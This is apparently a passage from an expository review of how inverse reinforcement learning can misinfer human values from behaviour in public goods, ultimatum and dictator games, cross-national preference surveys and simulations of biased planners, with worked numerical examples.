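Changing the game can also make most antisocial punishment disappear. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) had students in Valencia play either the standard game or a version in which the smallest contribution determined what everyone got from the project. Players punished higher contributors 33 per cent of the time in the standard game and 8 per cent in the other version, while punishment of lower contributors did not differ significantly. A reward function that depends only on who contributed more could not fit both results. It would also have to depend on what the contributions achieved, since a contribution above the minimum helps nobody in the second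 version.

In two online experiments with 544 and 495 people, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) found that participants who defected punished cooperators slightly more when cooperation was common than when it was rare. The opposite should happen if people punish anyone who behaves unusually, since cooperators are unusual where most people free ride. In the experiments, reported in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, participants chose between cooperating and defecting with a series of simulated partners and could then pay to punish them. The partners cooperated in either 60 or 40 per cent of rounds, and participants knew whether cooperation or defection was more common. Philippsen and colleagues think antisocial punishers may resent the pressure to cooperate, which is stronger when most others are cooperating.

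### Leaving out the past

Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to public goods games, though almost entirely to games without punishment. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) uses 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. The algorithm treats the average contribution of the other players as the situation and the player's own contribution as the action, and infers a reward for each combination. It also allows each player to switch between two reward functions, one cooperative and one selfish.

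About a fifth of players seemed to switch almost every other round. Hausladen and colleagues interpret these players as a distinct type who keep trying out both strategies. But random choice would also produce switching about half the time. Adding a second reward function improved predictions of new data but worsened a standard score that penalizes extra parameters. A player might also have one stable reward function that depends on something missing from the inputs. In games with punishment, an obvious candidate is the punishment the player just received.

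An invented two-round example shows what can happen when an analysis leaves out whether players have already been punished. In both rounds, each of 100 players contributes 5 tokens and has a teammate who contributes 20. The player can pay one token to take three from the teammate. In round one, 10 players do this. All 100 then learn that somebody has punished them. In round two, 60 punish the teammate.

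An algorithm that has only the contributions as input treats all 200 rounds as identical, and the player punishes in 70 of them. With β = 1, punishing is therefore worth ln(70/130) = −0.62 tokens compared with doing nothing. Since punishing costs one token, the algorithm infers that harming the teammate is worth +0.38 tokens to the player, which amounts to a mild dislike of generous people.

Now add one input, h, which is 1 if the player received punishment in the previous round and 0 otherwise:

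value of punishing = −1 + a + b · h

Here a is the value of harming a generous teammate when nobody has punished the player, and b is the amount past punishment adds to that value. Round one gives −1 + a = ln(10/90) = −2.20, so a is −1.20. Round two gives −1 + a + b = ln(60/40) = 0.41, so b is 2.60.

| Inputs | Situation | Share who punish | Inferred value of harming the teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
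| Contributions only | Both rounds | 35% | +0.38 tokens |
| Contributions and past punishment | Round one | 10% | −1.20 tokens |
| Contributions and past punishment | Round two | 60% | +1.41 tokens |

The sign has changed for players whom nobody has punished, who would rather not harm a generous teammate even when it costs them nothing. A machine that acted on the first reward function would take tokens from generous teammates whenever it could do so for free, even in groups where nobody had punished anyone.

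Even with the new input, b could also reflect boredom or experience with the game, since all 100 players were punished between the rounds. Separating these effects requires players who were not punished in round one, and real data include many of them. The formula also omits players' beliefs about who punished them. If they learned that it was another low contributor, they might leave the generous teammate alone, but the formula would still predict that 60 per cent attack. The choice depends on beliefs, as in Rabin's model of reciprocity, and the record does not contain them.

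Bruhin and colleagues included past punishment as an input in their reanalysis and still found that a large minority of players tended to punish high contributors. This suggests that, with real data, an algorithm given the history of punishment would still infer some dislike of generous people overall, though probably a weaker one than without that history.

### Mistaking strategy for taste

The algorithm makes a different error if it treats the other players' behaviour as independent of what the player does. Suppose a player cares only about money and knows that one deduction point will make a free rider contribute ten more tokens in the next round. The player pays one token now and gets back 0.4 × 10 = 4 tokens later, a profit of three. With β = 1, the player punishes 95 per cent of the time.

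An algorithm that takes the free rider's next contribution as given counts only the one token the player loses by punishing. To explain why the player punishes 95 per cent of the time, it has to attribute to the player a taste for hurting free riders worth four tokens. The mistake shows in the last round, when punishing can no longer raise the free rider's next contribution. The algorithm still predicts 95 per cent, but the player punishes only 27 per cent of the time, by accident.

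Real players do not behave like this selfish strategist. Bruhin and colleagues found that spending on punishment declined until the last of the ten rounds, when it jumped. At least some of the spending must therefore come from a taste for punishing. The jump also suggests that players had held back earlier for fear of retaliation, which is a strategic reason to punish less. An algorithm that ignored this fear would underestimate their taste for punishing.

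Retaliation can also be strategic. Spending one token on revenge is profitable if it has more than a one-in-three chance of preventing a deduction point in the next round. Otto (2026), in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, models revenge as a deterrent against cheating. The model predicts more revenge where people believe in defending their honour and plan for the long term, and data from 128 preindustrial societies and 272 modern regions support this. In the 16-city experiment, deterrence would have been unreliable because players had to guess whom to retaliate against. Bryson and colleagues report that people who received antisocial punishment often changed their contributions, but in no consistent direction. Still, a player may have retaliated believing it would work.

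An algorithm needs a model of how each player expects the others to respond in order to separate strategy from preferences. Skalse and Abate's results on mistaken beliefs apply here, so a small error in that model can greatly distort the inferred reward. Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by having people play once and asking what they expect.

In *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) asked students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, and what average they expected. In a second game, the students could also punish other players. Antisocial punishment, in which cooperators are punished, differed little between the four countries, although Turkish students had used it far more than American or British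 ones in earlier ten-round games. This suggests that part of the earlier gap came from repeated play, although the new samples were small.

American and British students contributed more than Moroccan and Turkish students. The two groups were about equally willing to match other people's contributions, but the Americans and Britons expected others to contribute more. An algorithm given only the contributions could have inferred that Americans and Britons care more about the common good.

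## Surveys, individual tasks and reframed games

Someone who chooses alone between two lotteries doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, unlike a player in a group game. Researchers have given such individual tasks, and surveys modelled on them, to people in dozens of countries. They have also rerun the classic games under new descriptions. How preference learning should account for a departure from simple maximizing depends on whether everyone shares it or whether it varies between people or appears only in certain settings.

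### Options learned by trial and error

In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024) gave 561 people the same choices in two forms. The participants lived in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. They first had to learn by trial and error what each option paid. Later they could read the prizes and odds on the screen. Points from both tasks were worth money.

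The learning task used eight abstract icons in four fixed pairs. The prize was ten points in two pairs and one point in the other two. In every pair, one icon gave the prize 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Participants chose from each pair 30 times and saw the results for both icons after each choice. They picked the better icon about 80 per cent of the time, and did no better when the prize was ten points than when it was one.

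The experimenters then rearranged the icons into new pairs and stopped showing results.

| New pair | Average points | Chose the better option after learning | Chose the better option when described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points at 75% or 1 point at 25% | 7.5 or 0.25 | 70% | 90% |
| 10 points at 75% or 1 point at 75% | 7.5 or 0.75 | 56% | 90% |
| 10 points at 25% or 1 point at 75% | 2.5 or 0.75 | 33% | 60% |

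Participants seem to have remembered how each icon compared with its old partner better than how much it paid. In the last row, the ten-point icon had usually lost to its partner and the one-point icon had usually won. Participants therefore picked the one-point icon two thirds of the time, which lost them 1.75 points on average. In the middle row, both icons had been winners, and participants were nearly indifferent between them although one paid ten times as much.

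The research team's blog post, *Reinforcement learning shapes economic preferences in 11 [very different] countries*, gives an everyday example. Someone eats at a dubious seafood restaurant because it is better than the terrible taco place around the corner, and ignores an average restaurant two blocks away that is better than both.

Anllo and colleagues describe the distortion with one number, ν, between 0 and 1. A person treats a prize of ten points as if it were 10ν points, and takes a prize of one point at face value. If ν is 1, the ten-point icon in the last row is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and the one-point icon 0.75. If ν is 0.1, the ten-point icon is worth only 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The person prefers the one-point icon when ν is below 0.3.

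Caution is another possible explanation, since the one-point icon pays out more often, but most participants chose the ten-point option when the odds were on the screen. People who learn from experience also tend to underweight rare events, which could also explain the result. Anllo and colleagues reply that this tendency would have to be much stronger than other experiments have found and would not explain why bigger prizes failed to improve learning.

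Participants chose the worse option in the last row more often than not in all 11 countries, and the countries did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the distortion is widespread, but weaker evidence that it is equally strong everywhere, because the researchers chose their sample size of about 50 people per country to detect the effect within each country, not to compare countries. Nearly all the participants had been to university, and their average age was 24. Anllo and colleagues say the sample is too narrow to prove that the effect is universal, and suggest testing rural people next.

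### What one correction could do

Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the choices in the last row imply that the one-point icon is worth 0.71 more than the ten-point icon, while the choices between described options imply that the ten-point option is worth 0.41 more. The participants presumably liked points just as much in both tasks. Because they chose the worse icon more often than the better one, the Boltzmann model is wrong even about which icon is better.

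If everyone shrinks large prizes by about the same factor, an engineer can build that factor into the human model and use the same model for everybody. With ν = 0.1, an icon that people treat as worth 0.25 pays an average of 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 if it came from a ten-point pair, but only 0.25 if it came from a one-point pair. The algorithm therefore has to know which options a person learned about side by side, and a record of the later choices does not contain this information.

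### Risk in described lotteries

In the described lotteries, participants chose between one point for certain and some chance of ten points. When the ten points were also certain, 94 per cent chose them. That share fell to 79 per cent at a 75 per cent chance, 72 per cent at a 50 per cent chance and 53 per cent at a 25 per cent chance. This time the countries differed significantly.

Anllo and colleagues also fitted ν to these choices. The median was 0.28 in Chile, where participants were very cautious, and 0.62 in Israel. A one-in-four chance of ten points is therefore worth 0.70 points to the median Chilean participant, who should prefer one point for certain, and 1.55 points to the median Israeli, who should gamble. If an engineer used the midpoint, 0.45, for everyone, the gamble would be valued at 1.13 points, and a machine acting on this estimate would gamble on the Chilean's behalf.

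The symbol ν means different things in the two tasks. In the lotteries, it describes a taste that a utility function can express, since people may care less about each extra point. In the learning task, it describes a distortion that makes people earn less than they could. The two values of ν were almost uncorrelated across participants (a correlation of 0.08), so an engineer cannot estimate one from the other.

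A person's attitude to risk is also hard to predict from their background. Answers to questionnaires on social status, religion and collectivism did not predict ν in either task. National indices such as the United Nations' Human Development Index did somewhat better for the lotteries, but the correlations were small.

### Preferences in 76 countries

Surveys provide much larger samples. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) presents the Global Preference Survey, which added twelve questions to the 2012 Gallup World Poll. About 80,000 people in 76 countries answered them, with representative samples of typically 1,000 per country. The questions cover patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and positive and negative reciprocity (returning favours and punishing unfair treatment).

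The survey measured most of these traits with a self-assessment and a hypothetical choice. For patience, respondents said how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more later. They also made five choices between money now and a larger sum in twelve months. Each answer determined the next offer, so the five choices narrowed the range in which the person would be indifferent and placed them at one of 32 possible positions. The researchers scaled the sums to the median household income in each country.

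For each trait, around four fifths of all pairs of countries had significantly different averages. The ten most patient countries were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and the ten most willing to take risks were all in the Middle East or Africa. But nationality accounted for only 13.5 per cent of the variation between individuals in patience, 12.3 per cent in altruism, 9 per cent in risk taking and 7 per cent in negative reciprocity.

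With a share of only 9 per cent, even a country whose average willingness to take risks is one standard deviation above the typical country's differs little from it. If the answers within each country follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country is more willing to take risks than a random person from the typical country only 59 per cent of the time. Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, but Falk and colleagues think it highly unlikely that error alone makes it larger than the variation between countries. A separate reward function for each country would therefore still misjudge most people's attitudes to risk. An engineer could start with the country's average and adjust it for each person as they make more choices.

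Women were more risk-averse than men in almost all of the 76 countries, by about a fifth of a standard deviation overall, but the link between age and patience varied from place to place.

Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, compared and combined the main international data sets. They found broadly similar patterns across the data sets, with some systematic differences that depended on how researchers had measured the preferences. A research blog summary, *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, adds that the combined data cover 116 countries and that countries' rankings are stable across representative samples. The rankings are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one questionnaire. The differences between countries may also have ancient origins. Becker, Enke and Falk (2018), in *Ancient Origins of the Global Variation in Economic Preferences*,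 found that two populations differ more in their preferences the longer ago their ancestors separated.

Within countries, people with higher incomes are more willing to take risks, but average willingness to take risks is often lower in richer countries. An algorithm trained only on national averages would therefore wrongly predict that rich people are more cautious than poorer people in the same country.

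### Survey answers and paid choices

The survey uses the questions that best predicted the choices of about 400 University of Bonn students playing for real money. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same questions work elsewhere by repeating the whole procedure with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States.

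Each student came to the laboratory twice, a week apart. In one session they made paid choices about risk and time and answered survey questions about their behaviour towards others. The other session swapped the topics. The risk task, for instance, was a list of 21 choices between an even chance of 1,000 points and a certain amount that rose from row to row. The row where a student switched to the certain amount measured their attitude to risk.

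Many of the survey questions predicted paid choices in all five countries, though the strength of the link varied and was not always large. Hypothetical versions of the paid task predicted best. Self-assessments predicted less well, and the best self-assessment question differed between countries. Predictions were relatively poor for negative reciprocity in most countries, and for several preferences in Kenya.

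Kosfeld and colleagues also used principal component analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that rise and fall together. Paid and hypothetical choices fell into the same groups, but self-assessments formed groups of their own. Paid choices better captured differences between countries, such as their level of corruption, while survey answers better predicted differences between individuals, such as who smokes or invests. The second result may overstate the survey's predictive power. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Surveys and Behavioral Experiments*, an earlier report on three of the countries, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2025) cautioned that students had reported their own real-life behaviour in the same way as they had answered the survey.

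Economists disagree about which measure is better, and Kosfeld and colleagues say their data cannot settle the question. An engineer with both kinds of data shouldn't treat them as two noisy readings of one reward function. Otherwise, a person who claims to love risk but always takes the certain payment would appear mildly cautious, which may match neither their choices nor their self-image.

### An ultimatum game at the bank

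Using surveys and individual tasks to measure a person's preference assumes that the preference is fairly stable. Experiments that change only the description of a game give reason to doubt this assumption.

The usual ultimatum game comes with rules but no story, so players have to decide what kind of situation they are in. In *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, Lightner, Barclay and Hagen (2017) recruited players online and had each pair divide one dollar. Some played the ordinary game. Others played with the same rules and payoffs but read a story in which they were a customer and a banker exchanging currency, and the division would set the bank's fee.

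In a pilot with 374 people, proposers in the ordinary game offered 43.5 per cent on average. Proposers who played the customer offered the banker 18 per cent, and those who played the banker offered the customer 69 per cent. The main experiment used more detailed stories and confirmed the prediction, with effects of about one and two standard deviations.

No choice of Fehr and Schmidt's fairness weights can explain an offer of 69 per cent. In their formula every responder accepts an even split, so offering more than half costs the proposer money and leaves them with less than the responder. A reward function could fit the data if its inputs included the fact that the money was a bank fee. Without that input, a machine that had learned from the ordinary game would pay a banker 43.5 cents when the customers paid 18.

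This result is compatible with Henrich and colleagues' preferred reading of the fifteen-society experiments, because they also argued that players look for a familiar situation and follow its rules. The bank story did not entirely replace players' usual ideas of fairness. In the pilot, players said that a fair fee was 8.4 per cent for exchanging currency but 31.3 per cent in the game. Bankers and customers also refused more offers than responders in the ordinary game did. The researchers expected that describing the dollar as a windfall to share would bring offers closer together around half, but they found no evidence that it did.

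Shorter cues usually have smaller, sometimes surprising, effects. Lightner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lee Cronk had Maasai herders in Kenya play a trust game. In this game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. Some players heard one extra sentence, which called it an *osotua* game, after a Maasai tradition of lasting gift relationships. They sent 28 per cent of their money, and the others sent 35 per cent. *Osotua* gifts depend on need, so the smaller transfers do not mean that the tradition makes people less generous, but an algorithm that equates generosity with the amount sent would infer that it does.

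### Earned money

Players usually divide money that an experimenter has just handed them, and they might be less generous with money they had worked for. Harrison and El Mouden (2011), in *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour*, tested this on students and staff at the University of Oxford. In a dictator game, 90 people received between £2 and £10 and could give any part of it to the charity Oxfam. A third got the money without working, a third earned it by filling boxes with plastic pipette tips, and a third earned it by holding a painful squat.

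People gave practically the same share in all three groups, but the test may have been weak. Of the 60 people who worked, 36 felt that they had earned the money, but only 24 felt that they owned it, a slightly higher proportion than among people who had done nothing. Harrison and El Mouden also cite a meta-analysis in which dictators gave less, on average, when they had earned the money.

In a public goods game with 72 people, only the players who had never heard of game theory contributed less after the pipette task than after the squat. The difference barely reached statistical significance and disappeared in the following rounds. Harrison and El Mouden call their data "not unduly worrying" for standard games, though they want larger studies. On this evidence, an engineer should record where the money came from, because without that record people could look more generous with their wages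 than they are.

### The Ik in famine and afterwards

Hardship can change behaviour more than any wording of a game. In *The Mountain People* (1972), the anthropologist Colin Turnbull portrayed the Ik of Uganda as a people who had given up caring for one another. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020), by Cathryn Townsend and colleagues, reports the results of dictator games played by Ik villagers. When the game was presented without any special description, the Ik gave about as much as players elsewhere in the world. They gave more when the experimenters referred to the Ik custom of sharing with people in need or the belief that spirits punish selfishness.

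Turnbull had lived with the Ik during a severe famine. Townsend and colleagues accept that he may have seen real selfishness, but argue that sharing returned once people had something to share. Nobody ran dictator games during the famine, so the comparison is between an ethnographer's account and a later experiment. An algorithm that had learned from behaviour during the famine, without an input for hunger, could easily have inferred that people didn't care about others when they were just short of food.

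The experiment with the Ik gives defenders of the games some support, because it was brief and still corrected a famous misjudgment of the Ik. But critics can point out that its results changed when the game was described differently.

### What the games measure

*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (Jiménez-Buedo, 2026), a philosophical critique, argues that such results do not measure a preference. It mainly criticizes the philosopher Francesco Guala's comparison of the ultimatum game to a thermometer that researchers can carry from one society to another to measure people's sensitivity to norms.

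Early thermometers were crude too, and scientists had no independent definition of temperature to check them against. They gradually improved both the concept and the instruments, using each to refine the other. Jiménez-Buedo accepts that a measure of generosity could start out equally circular, but sees little sign that researchers have refined it in this way. They have used the dictator game to study altruism, obedience to norms and even ethnic bias in postwar Bosnia. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Christoph Engel nonetheless pooled 445 studies and called the amount given "generosity" without defining the term.

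Experiments with altered rules add to the doubt. Dictators give less when they can hide their choice, and many take money from the other player when the rules allow it. Some researchers conclude that dictators in the standard game give to avoid looking mean, or because they think the experimenter expects it. Others, including Krupka and Weber, attribute both giving and taking to norms.

Comparing societies is also difficult because players may understand the same game differently. The Machiguenga, who hardly ever refused low offers, told Henrich that they did not feel mistreated by a low offer, only unlucky that chance had made the other person the proposer. An analyst who fits Fehr and Schmidt's formula to their choices will find almost no dislike of getting less than the other player. But the Machiguenga might object strongly in a situation they saw as unfair.

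Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr have defended the measurement view on practical grounds, arguing that the games can measure social preferences whichever theory of those preferences turns out to be right. Jiménez-Buedo's objection is strongest against claims such as "women are more generous than men", which go beyond the experiment. It matters less to researchers who only test whether a particular change affects what people give, and Jiménez-Buedo considers the games valuable for that purpose.

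A machine will use a reward function in situations that the training data did not include, so the most relevant evidence is whether choices in games predict behaviour outside them. Harrison and El Mouden describe three field studies that tested this. Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found that Brazilian fishermen who contributed more in a public goods game used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape. Devesh Rustagi and colleagues found that Ethiopian groups with more conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do, managed their shared forests better. But Shakti Lamba found that Indian villagers' contributions in the game did not predict whether they would exploit a real shared resource.

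## Reward inference tested on simulated and real people

Field studies can check whether choices in a game predict behaviour outside it, but nobody can observe a real person's reward function to check whether an algorithm has inferred it correctly. People's own accounts of their values may be biased too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore tested reward inference on simulated people. A programmer can give a simulated person a reward function and a bias, then compare the inferred reward function with the true one to measure the size of the error in particular cases.

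### The short-sighted walker

Chan and colleagues started with a perfect planner, who values each action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. They then changed one part of this calculation at a time to create different types of simulated people. Some ignored everything beyond the next few steps. Others overestimated the chance of good outcomes, weighed losses more heavily than gains, or judged a course of action by its best moment. Another type was Boltzmann-rational.

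One test environment was a five-by-five grid of ice with a hole and two rewards. Every move had a one-in-five chance of slipping sideways, and falling into the hole subtracted ten points. Suppose the larger reward is worth 4 points and the smaller one is worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner takes a detour around the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the path what the smaller reward is worth. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. An algorithm that correctly models the walker as short-sighted can therefore learn more from this walker than from the perfect planner.

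The same thing happened with a simulated driver joining a lane of traffic. There were four possible reward functions, so a blind guess would give the true one a probability of 25 per cent. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward function they had, and the algorithm typically still gave the true one a probability of 25 per cent. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed highly enough, and merged otherwise. For this driver, the typical probability rose to about 50 per cent.

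These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When the algorithm instead assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. If the walker takes the small reward nearby without ever considering the distant one, the Boltzmann model leads the algorithm to infer that the distant reward isn't much larger.

In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This result looks more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem on discount factors, partly because the simulated problem was easier. In the randomly generated environments, for example, the algorithm only had to choose among 64 reward functions, which excluded most of the wrong ones that could have fitted the behaviour.

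All of these biases affect planning. None of the simulated people disliked unequal payoffs or followed a sharing norm, so the results don't show that unselfishness makes values harder to infer. Pessimism is the simulated bias closest to behavior in the bargaining experiments, because proposers in several small-scale societies made offers as if they expected the worst from responders.

### Adjusting the rationality parameter

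An easier remedy is to keep the Boltzmann formula and choose β more carefully. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, first gave simulated people a known reward function and found the β that best matched their choices. The reward function had to be known because choices determine only the product of β and the reward differences. They then used the fitted β to infer unknown reward functions, and compared the results with those from a default β of 1.

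The fitted β helped considerably when people were Boltzmann-rational but careless. Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. Under the true reward function, the probability that someone slips and picks an option two points worse than the alternative is 12 per cent if β is 1, but only 0.25 per cent if β is 3. An algorithm that assumes β = 3 will therefore almost rule out the true reward function after a single slip.

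Fitting β improved inference for biased people who were short-sighted or judged an experience by its best moment, although an algorithm that knew the bias often did much better. It didn't help with optimists or pessimists, because their best-fitting β changed from one reward function to the next, so Ghosal and colleagues could not carry it over from the known reward function to an unknown one. For some strong forms of this bias, the Boltzmann formula could not reproduce the behaviour well with any reward function.

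An invented ultimatum game shows why β cannot correct for pessimism. A selfish proposer can offer an even split of ten coins, which responders always accept, or try to keep eight, which they accept 80 per cent of the time. The greedier offer earns 6.4 coins on average and the even split earns 5. In the formula Ghosal and colleagues used, a biased person multiplies the true probability of each outcome by exp(τ · value) and rescales the results to add up to one. With τ = −0.2, the proposer thinks responders accept the greedier offer only 45 per cent of the time, which makes it seem worth 3.6 coins. If the proposer's β is 1, they choose the even split 81 per cent of the time.

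An algorithm that assumes accurate beliefs and β = 1 attributes these choices to a taste for fairness worth 2.8 coins. Assuming a higher β lowers the estimate, but never below 1.4 coins, the average amount the proposer gives up by splitting evenly. Fitting β doesn't help either. If the experimenter asked the proposer to care only about money and then fitted β to the choices, the best value would be zero, because the proposer usually picks the option that earns less. The algorithm would then treat all later offers as random and learn nothing from them.

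Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who navigated a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. The fitted β improved inference from the navigation, which was difficult, but made little difference to inference from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The experimenters had told these people which reward function to pursue, so they knew what the algorithm should infer. The experiment therefore tested how the algorithm handles people's mistakes, and it provides little evidence about whether the algorithm can find out what people care about.

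### Learning the bias from behaviour

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, had earlier tried to learn the bias itself. They give the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it, having underestimated the work. An algorithm that instead assumes the student has a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine that acted on this inference might delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

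Their method trains a neural network to predict a person's route, biases included, from a map and a reward function. The algorithm then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward function until the network's route matches the person's. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. They also assumed either that the algorithm knew the person's reward function for some of the maps, or that the person was close to optimal. When they assumed near-optimality, the network started as an imitation of an optimal planner, and the algorithm then adjusted the network and the reward function together.

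They tested the method on twelve kinds of simulated people, with and without random errors. The score is the reward that a machine could collect by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum:

| What the algorithm assumed about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Unknown bias, with some reward functions known | 90% |
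| Unknown bias, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Unknown bias, with neither kind of help | 3% |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the network was a mediocre planner. A conventional program that assumed an optimal person and calculated routes exactly beat both successful learned models on all six kinds of people who made no random errors, including the five biased kinds. When Shah and colleagues added random errors, the conventional program's score fell as low as 9 per cent. Better networks should reduce the performance lost by learning the bias, as the researchers expected, but the method would still have to assume that people plan in the same way in different tasks. The researchers thought this unlikely to hold for tasks that differ much.

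### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann formula also treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones, although people tend to repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the algorithm already knows that the commuter wants a short trip, the usual formula still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the formula to whole policies. They assume that the commuter sticks to one habit, and that better habits are more likely than worse ones. Their model therefore predicts route A on the fifth day.

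This can also affect what an algorithm infers about values. Suppose there are only two routes, β = 1, and route B is one point better. A commuter who chooses afresh every morning takes route A four days in a row only 0.5 per cent of the time, while one who chooses once and then sticks to that route does so 27 per cent of the time. An algorithm that assumes fresh choices will therefore treat four days on route A as strong evidence that the commuter prefers it, but one that allows for habits will remain unsure.

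Laidlaw and Dragan tested their Boltzmann model and the usual one on recordings of real people playing a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Both models had the correct goal of the game. In all three kitchens studied, the usual model predicted a player's next move no better than random guessing. With less than three minutes of data from the player it was predicting, their own model did almost as well as a network trained on the moves of many other players. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the usual model cannot explain people's behaviour with the right reward function, an algorithm cannot use it to infer that function from their behaviour.

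### A cooking game with two groups

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) used a version of the same game to test whether IRL can learn the values of different cultural groups. They recruited 300 US adults online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to share more.

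Each participant controlled one of two chefs in a divided kitchen. A computer program controlled the other chef, but participants did not know this. Each round lasted 60 seconds, and chefs earned ten points for every soup they made, which took three onions. The left-hand chef had onions close to the stove, while the right-hand chef had to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef could put an onion on a "cooperation bridge" for the other chef, but this took time away from cooking.

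In the first round participants played on the left, and the program asked for help whenever it passed the bridge with empty hands. In the second round they played on the right. Half of them, chosen at random, had a partner who passed them onions, and the other half had a partner who never did. In the third round they played on the left again.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (0.21). Oliveira and colleagues divided this round into 2,958 short records, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. Participants put 476 of the onions, or 16 per cent, on the bridge.

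The researchers then ran maximum-entropy IRL separately on each group's records. A neural network calculated the reward from 18 numbers describing the situation, such as the chef's position and whether the other chef was holding an onion. The algorithm adjusted the reward so that an agent trained to collect it would reach each situation about as often as the participants had. For comparison, the researchers trained one agent only on records in which participants shared the onion and another only on records in which they kept it.

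The researchers compared the agents by a sharing ratio, the average reward per step for taking an onion to the bridge divided by the average for taking it to one's own pot. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent trained only on keeping. The Latino-trained agent also had a higher ratio than the White-trained one in six rearranged kitchens. The learned difference therefore carries over to new layouts, but participants had played only in the original kitchen, so the tests don't show that people would behave the same way in the new ones.

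### How much the groups overlapped

The difference between the groups was small compared with the differences within them. Dividing the gap of 0.10 onions by the pooled standard deviation of 0.238 gives a standardized difference of 0.42. The figure was 0.40 in an earlier version of the work, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023). If sharing rates followed two bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.40 would mean that the curves overlap by 84 per cent and that a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant 61 per cent of the time.

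These percentages are rough because the real distributions cannot be bell curves. The standard deviations exceed the averages, and nobody can share fewer than zero onions, so many participants probably shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot. The published test statistic avoids this problem and implies that group membership accounted for about 4 per cent of the variance in sharing. In the earlier version, gender, age, race and political orientation together explained 8 per cent. A reward function for the average member of either group would therefore be a poor guide to most individuals, as it was in the bargaining experiments.

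Gender complicates the comparison. In the first round men shared more than women, and the researchers estimated that this difference was twice as large as the one between the groups. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino participants but only 22 per cent of the White participants. The groups still differed significantly when the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But they trained the agents on each group's unadjusted play, so the "Latino" reward function partly reflects the larger share of men. Training agents separately on men's and women's play would probably have produced reward functions that differed at least as much as those of the two groups.

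It is also unclear what participants were trading off. They were paid a flat $2 for about ten minutes, so sharing an onion reduced their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues say this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. The researchers also did not ask what participants believed about the other player. Someone may have shared out of concern for the partner, because the partner had asked, or in the hope of getting help later.

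### Sharing after receiving help

Another result from the experiment bears more directly on whether the reward functions are right. Participants whose partner had helped them in the second round roughly doubled their sharing between the first round and the third. Those whose partner had not helped shared about as much as before. Both groups had gained practice and played on the harder side of the kitchen, so neither can explain the increase.

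A fixed reward function like the researchers' cannot represent this change, because none of its 18 inputs records past help. Suppose a participant passes on 10 per cent of their onions before receiving help and 20 per cent afterwards. An algorithm that learned equally from both rounds would predict 15 per cent throughout, which is too high for a stranger and too low for someone who has helped.

Oliveira and colleagues avoided the conflict by training only on the first round, so their agents would keep sharing at first-round rates however a partner treated them. Adding past help to the inputs would improve the predictions, as adding past punishment does in public goods games, but it would not explain why participants' sharing changed. Participants may have been repaying kindness. They may also have decided that sharing was normal in this game, or learned from experience how much time putting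 an onion on the bridge saves. These explanations lead to different predictions about how participants would treat a new partner.

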